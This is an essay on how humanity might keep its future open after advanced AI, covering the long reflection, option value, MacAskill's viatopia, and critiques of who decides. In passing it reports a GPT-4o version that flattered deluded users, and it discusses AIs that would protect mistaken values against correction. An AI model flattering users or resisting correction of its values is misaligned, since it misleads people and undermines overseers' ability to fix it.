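One answer is to describe an ideal society and try to build it. Philosophers have proposed ideal societies since Plato's *Republic*, and many of their utopias now look like dystopias. With advanced AI, people could train a superintelligent system to pursue one moral theory and then put it in charge. Someone who chose classical utilitarianism because she was 30 per cent confident in it, and less confident in every rival, would by her own estimate have a 70 per cent chance of choosing a mistaken theory. If the AI kept its goal, no later generation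 could correct the mistake.

Blueprints at least show readers what their authors want, so readers can challenge those values more easily than the hidden assumptions that Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise in *Democratising Risk*.

People who disagree about the ideal future may still agree about what to avoid, and Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with dystopias that would be bad under most theories of value. A utilitarian, a Catholic and a libertarian could all oppose a regime that tortured digital minds for fun, but they would probably disagree about the comfortable tyranny if its subjects were happy. A society that only avoided agreed horrors would also have no reason to prefer a future worth 80 to one worth 5, since both could be free of torture.

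A related approach is to fix the most urgent problems one at a time. The philosopher Karl Popper called this "piecemeal engineering", and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls it "protopianism". Its great merit is that reformers can see whether a reform worked. MacAskill objects that it doesn't help people choose between problems that arise together. For example, AI might cure diseases that are killing people now, which is a reason to hurry, but hurrying might also help a dictator take over. His objection is a little unfair to piecemeal reformers, who weigh costs against benefits all the time. The bigger problem is that their method relies on being able to try again, which would be impossible once a dictatorship was locked in.

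### Keeping options open

Bostrom's advice is, roughly, to make sure people can try again. He argues that if we are deeply unsure about our ultimate aims, there is "great option value" in preserving and improving our ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it.

Some people argue for preventing extinction even if we don't know whether the future will be good. Extinction is permanent, whereas survivors who concluded that civilisation did more harm than good could wind it down, or at least not spread it to other stars.

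Suppose that a future in which humanity survives has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 20 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20, and that stopping a bad future makes it worth 0. If nobody can stop the bad futures, survival is worth 12 − 8 = 4 on average. If people always stop them in time, survival is worth 12, so the option to stop adds 8 points. But if only a tenth of the bad futures contain people who are both able and willing to stop, survival is worth 12 − 7.2 = 4.8, and the option adds only 0.8 points.

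*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, argues that something like the last case is realistic. A sadistic dictator, for example, won't carefully examine whether his empire should exist. The essay quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who think that preventing extinction is good in expectation but that option value adds little to the case for it, because most of the expected harm comes from futures run by indifferent or malicious agents. It also quotes Lukas Gloor, who grants that the argument still has some force, because even thoughtful descendants may have some harm left to prevent, and they will know much more than we do.

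The options we keep open include bad ones. A civilisation that could still do anything could lose control and end up in the worst future available, a risk that one commenter on the essay calls "option disvalue". Keeping options open is therefore a good policy only to the extent that we can trust the people who will choose among them.

### The long reflection

To help people choose better, Ord and MacAskill have proposed that humanity first make itself safe from existential catastrophe (broad), then work out what is valuable, and only then do anything vast and irreversible, such as settling the stars. The wiki entry *Long reflection* lists suggestions for how long this might take, from "centuries (or more)" to perhaps a million years.

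By Bostrom's reasoning about delay, even 10,000 years of reflection would be worthwhile if it made the rest of a billion-year future slightly better. But if there were a one-in-10,000 chance each year that somebody seized power, started a ruinous war or sent an unauthorised fleet to the stars, humanity would have only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding all three for that long. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent, the annual risk would have to stay below about one in a million.

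In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) doubts that anyone could prevent major change for so long without doing great damage. He argues that within a few decades, many small local choices add up to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing them all would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war and pandemics. People would also get used to a static world and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

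Supporters can reply that they need to ban only what is impossible to undo, such as sending self-copying probes to other galaxies. People could still do things that are merely hard to reverse, like founding cities and religions or inventing new machines. That would be much less stifling than the world Hanson describes. But someone would still have to enforce the ban everywhere, and a would-be dictator would have a strong reason to take control of the enforcers.

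A pause could also make people worse at thinking. If it stopped economic growth, one group could gain only at another's expense, and people might use moral arguments to fight over who got what. With fewer practical failures to expose bad ideas, ideas might spread because people enjoyed believing them. Superintelligent AI might shorten the pause by working through the arguments in days, although people would still need time to understand and accept its conclusions.

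Reflection helps only if people start with reasonable aims and are willing to give them up. Another commenter on the option-value essay illustrates this with a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, that pauses for a long reflection on whether to make them green or blue.

### A place to steer from

MacAskill now prefers viatopia, a broader idea that includes the long reflection as one possible version. He introduced it in August 2025 and explained it in a separate essay in January 2026. Forethought's essay compares humanity to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who don't know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground and look around.

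The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, including wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. To choose its direction well, a society would also need people who want to examine their values, and debates in which the better arguments tend to win.

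In an interview for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good, Rob Wiblin asked MacAskill whether it is rather empty to say that we should first reach a position from which we are likely to reach a good future. MacAskill agreed that viatopia is mainly a framework for organising our thinking. He cares less about his current answers than about the questions it raises, such as how widely power should be spread, who should have it, and when and how people should make the biggest decisions.

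What people should aim for depends on how a good future is likely to come about. If removing the obvious evils is enough, almost any decent society is a viatopia. If people need to converge on the right values, honest debate and good advisers matter most. If moral trade is the likeliest route, as MacAskill believes, many groups need a real share of power and some way to enforce their bargains. So people who all want viatopia could support quite different institutions.

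The best reason to prefer a good method to a fixed goal comes from Forethought's discussion of what values to give AI. An AI with a slightly mistaken way of thinking about ethics might notice and correct its errors, whereas an AI with slightly mistaken values would be more likely to protect them. The same seems true of societies, so a good way of deciding is an easier target than a good final answer.

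Viatopia is less neutral than it looks, though. Most people want their society to be rich and technologically advanced, but Cremer and Kemp describe a humanity that lives fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress. Someone who considers that ideal has little use for the power to settle galaxies, and might reasonably fear that somebody would use it.

*Viatopia and Buy-In* suggests that viatopia could win broad support because most people are satisficers, who are content once their main needs and desires are met. Advanced AI should make it easy to give them far more than that. This might help a society get started on viatopia, but contented people may see little point in the hard thinking that is supposed to come next.

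In a reply to MacAskill, Charbel Raphael proposes a mixture: small communities that try out their own utopias, a "protopia budget" for urgent problems, and viatopia as a shared culture. The shared culture would be the hardest part to create, because shared values usually come from history, not design. The small communities would provide evidence about how people like to live, since anyone could see which ones people joined or left. But that evidence could be misleading if a community was pleasant only because it lived off its neighbours.

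### What to look for after a transition

Even if people disagreed about where their society should go, they could check within a few years of the transition whether it could still change course. The table lists five features that would make a society more likely to keep that ability, with a test for each.

| Feature | End or means? | A test | Where it conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real choice for individuals | Both | Can people leave a job, a community or an AI adviser without ruin? | Some people would choose to create and own digital minds |
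| Dispersed power | Mostly a means | Could everyone else together stop the strongest person, company or state? | Dangerous weapons may need central control |
| Ability to reverse decisions | A means | Has anyone recently undone a major law or removed a leader? | Bargains and basic rights need to last |
| Freedom to form views | Both | Can people easily hear the best case against their rulers and their own beliefs? | Some knowledge helps people build weapons |
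| Fair treatment of new minds | An end | Can independent investigators find out how owners treat them? | Votes for minds that can copy themselves could swamp everyone else's |

The comfortable tyranny fails at least the middle three tests, however happy its subjects are. The thriving world passes those three, but it might still fail the last one without its human citizens noticing.

Fair treatment of new minds is an end in itself because, if digital minds can suffer, mistreating them is wrong even if it doesn't affect the rest of history. The ability to reverse decisions is only a means, since hardly anyone thinks a parliament's ability to bring back slavery is valuable in itself. People disagree about whether real choice and the freedom to form views are ends or means. A hedonist values them only for their effects, while many others think a life that somebody else has planned is worse for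 that reason alone.

The sharpest conflict is between dispersing power and staying safe. If many groups could each build a misaligned superintelligence or a deadly virus, it might be safest to let one powerful group guide everyone through the danger, as in the case of the world government. MacAskill rejects this view, though he doesn't think it's crazy. Any single ruler probably has mistaken values, and people who have won absolute power include Stalin, Hitler and Mao. Rulers also have few equals to push back and make them reconsider.

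Dispersed power has its own dangers. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, discusses MacAskill's favourite example of an open period, the Hundred Schools of Thought in ancient China. MacAskill compares the culture of that time to molten glass because it could still take many shapes. The post points out that historians also call it the Warring States period. Competition between states may have encouraged new ideas, but with today's weapons it could kill everyone.

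MacAskill's biggest worry about dispersed power is extortion, which a society that relied on moral trade would have to prevent without banning honest bargains.

Being able to reverse everything would also make trade harder. A minority might accept distant galaxies in return for leaving the Milky Way to the majority, but not if the majority could cancel the deal a century later. A society that can reverse any decision could also repeal its ban on torture. Constitutions usually handle this by making some rules much harder to change than others, which is sensible, but somebody has to decide which rules to protect.

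### Delays, deadlines and better advice

MacAskill has suggested several ways to keep the future open, but warns that many may be mistaken or even harmful.

The broadest proposal is to delay decisions that nobody could undo, above all by slowing the intelligence explosion. A country with a long lead could slow down at the crucial moment and still stay ahead. Its rivals might accept its lead if it credibly promised to share the benefits and respect their sovereignty. MacAskill thinks such a promise would be in the leader's interest, since 80 per cent of an enormous pie is better than an 80 per cent chance of the whole pie and a 20 per cent chance of nothing.

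A delay would most likely fail because someone cheats. If an agreement stopped companies from training new models but let them keep buying chips, the first company to break it could develop AI faster than anyone had before. MacAskill therefore sees more promise in limiting the supply of computing power, which is easier to monitor. Delay also favours whoever benefits from the present arrangement, such as companies that already own digital minds.

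Laws that expire unless legislators renew them deal with that problem by forcing a new decision. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. About half of national constitutions last no longer than that. MacAskill's modern example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders began with interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join the United States, and replaced them with definitive ones about nine years later. If AI makes history move much faster, a law could expire after a set amount of computation instead of a set number of years.

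Renewal can easily become a formality, especially if those who gain from a law control the vote. George W. Bush declared a national emergency after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and American presidents have renewed it every year for more than two decades. Requiring renewal can also let good laws lapse. If a law protecting digital minds had a 90 per cent chance of renewal every 20 years, it would have only about a one-in-three chance of lasting two centuries.

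A pause on claiming space resources would keep one country or company from turning a brief lead into a permanent one. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a group that captured a small part of it could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. A treaty might ban large claims from the start, or only once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. MacAskill also suggests adding a clause to an ordinary space agreement now, while hardly anyone objects, requiring international consent for travel beyond the solar system.

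Such a clause would be easy to pass because countries would be giving up something they don't yet believe they could have. It might be easy to ignore for the same reason, and MacAskill expects only a few years between countries realising it is possible and it happening. The United States already takes a permissive view of private mining in space, and with the launch monopoly discussed on Forethought's podcast, it could break a treaty with little fear of competition. A treaty written today might also be worse than one written later with AI's help, which is a good reason to make it temporary.

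AI could also help people reason better by checking facts, making forecasts, and advising politicians or people choosing a career. An independent agency could rate models on how accurate they are, how well their confidence matches their accuracy, and whether their users understand an issue better afterwards. MacAskill worries most that people will use such tools too little, because officials distrust them or can't get permission to buy them in time.

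Commercial pressure seems at least as likely to spoil the idea, since users often like an assistant that agrees with them. In the interview, Wiblin and MacAskill recall a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that praised the insight of people who thought the FBI was talking to them through the television. Many users protested when OpenAI later withdrew GPT-4o. MacAskill read a lot of their complaints and concluded that these users missed its friendliness more than its flattery. If he is right, companies could build assistants that are both warm and honest, but they would need a reason to do so.

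MacAskill would like AI to improve its users' values by helping them think through moral dilemmas, but not by telling them that Kant was right. Wiblin raised the opposing argument that an AI with no idea of a good world may be the safest kind, because it would have no reason to seek power. MacAskill called this "a great argument" but wasn't sure whether it worked. AI systems learn from the writing of people who have goals, so one without a goal of its own might pick up a bad one. Researchers would have to run experiments to find out.

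### Who gets to decide?

A small number of people have had most of the influence on both of these discussions, about AI's character and about humanity's potential. *Democratising Risk*, which Cremer and Kemp first posted in 2021, gives the fullest objection to this. They call the dominant view of existential risk "techno-utopian". It combines total utilitarianism and strong longtermism with transhumanism, the belief that exploring radically altered forms of human life, including digital ones, is valuable.

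Few people seem to hold all three views. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. When the World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2007, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. Yet institutions that study existential risk have received hundreds of millions of dollars, and their ideas have reached the United Nations and the British government.

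Cremer and Kemp also think the long reflection comes too late. Ord wants humanity to reach safety first and discuss its potential afterwards. They argue that people can't tell which risks threaten their potential until they know what that potential is. Ord writes that "we" will have time to think once "we" have steered humanity to safety, and Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" are. Someone who fears engineered viruses might accept worldwide surveillance to prevent them, while someone who fears tyranny would see the surveillance as the danger.

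People can work on some risks before they agree on what the best future would be, as Cremer and Kemp mention. Almost nobody wants a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike would destroy many good futures on anyone's view of what is good. But this agreement is limited. A transhumanist may see slower technological progress as a loss of potential, while someone else sees it as the best protection we have.

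Unpopular views can be right, as Cremer and Kemp accept. The first people to call for the abolition of slavery didn't represent their societies either. A small group is entitled to argue for an unusual idea of the future, and others are free to ignore it. The objection is much stronger when the group can act on its idea without asking anyone, as an AI company can when it sets the values of a system that advises millions of people.

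MacAskill's favourite precedent for an open-ended founding, the US constitution of 1787, illustrates the problem. He admires the few dozen men who drew it up for locking in a method of government that allowed free debate and change, when they could have given absolute power to one family. But no woman and no enslaved person helped write it. The constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and prohibited any amendment to that clause until then. Slavery lasted until 1865, and it took a civil war to end it.

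Cremer and Kemp want the public to deliberate about which risks are worth taking. MacAskill also favours deliberation, along with assemblies of citizens chosen by lot and better voting methods, such as letting people vote for every candidate they approve of. He notes that big institutions have adopted almost none of what researchers have learned about voting, because changing the rules changes who has power. An assembly chosen by lot would be far more representative than the US constitutional convention of 1787 or the staff of an AI company, but it would still leave out future generations and any digital minds, who would live with its decisions for longest.
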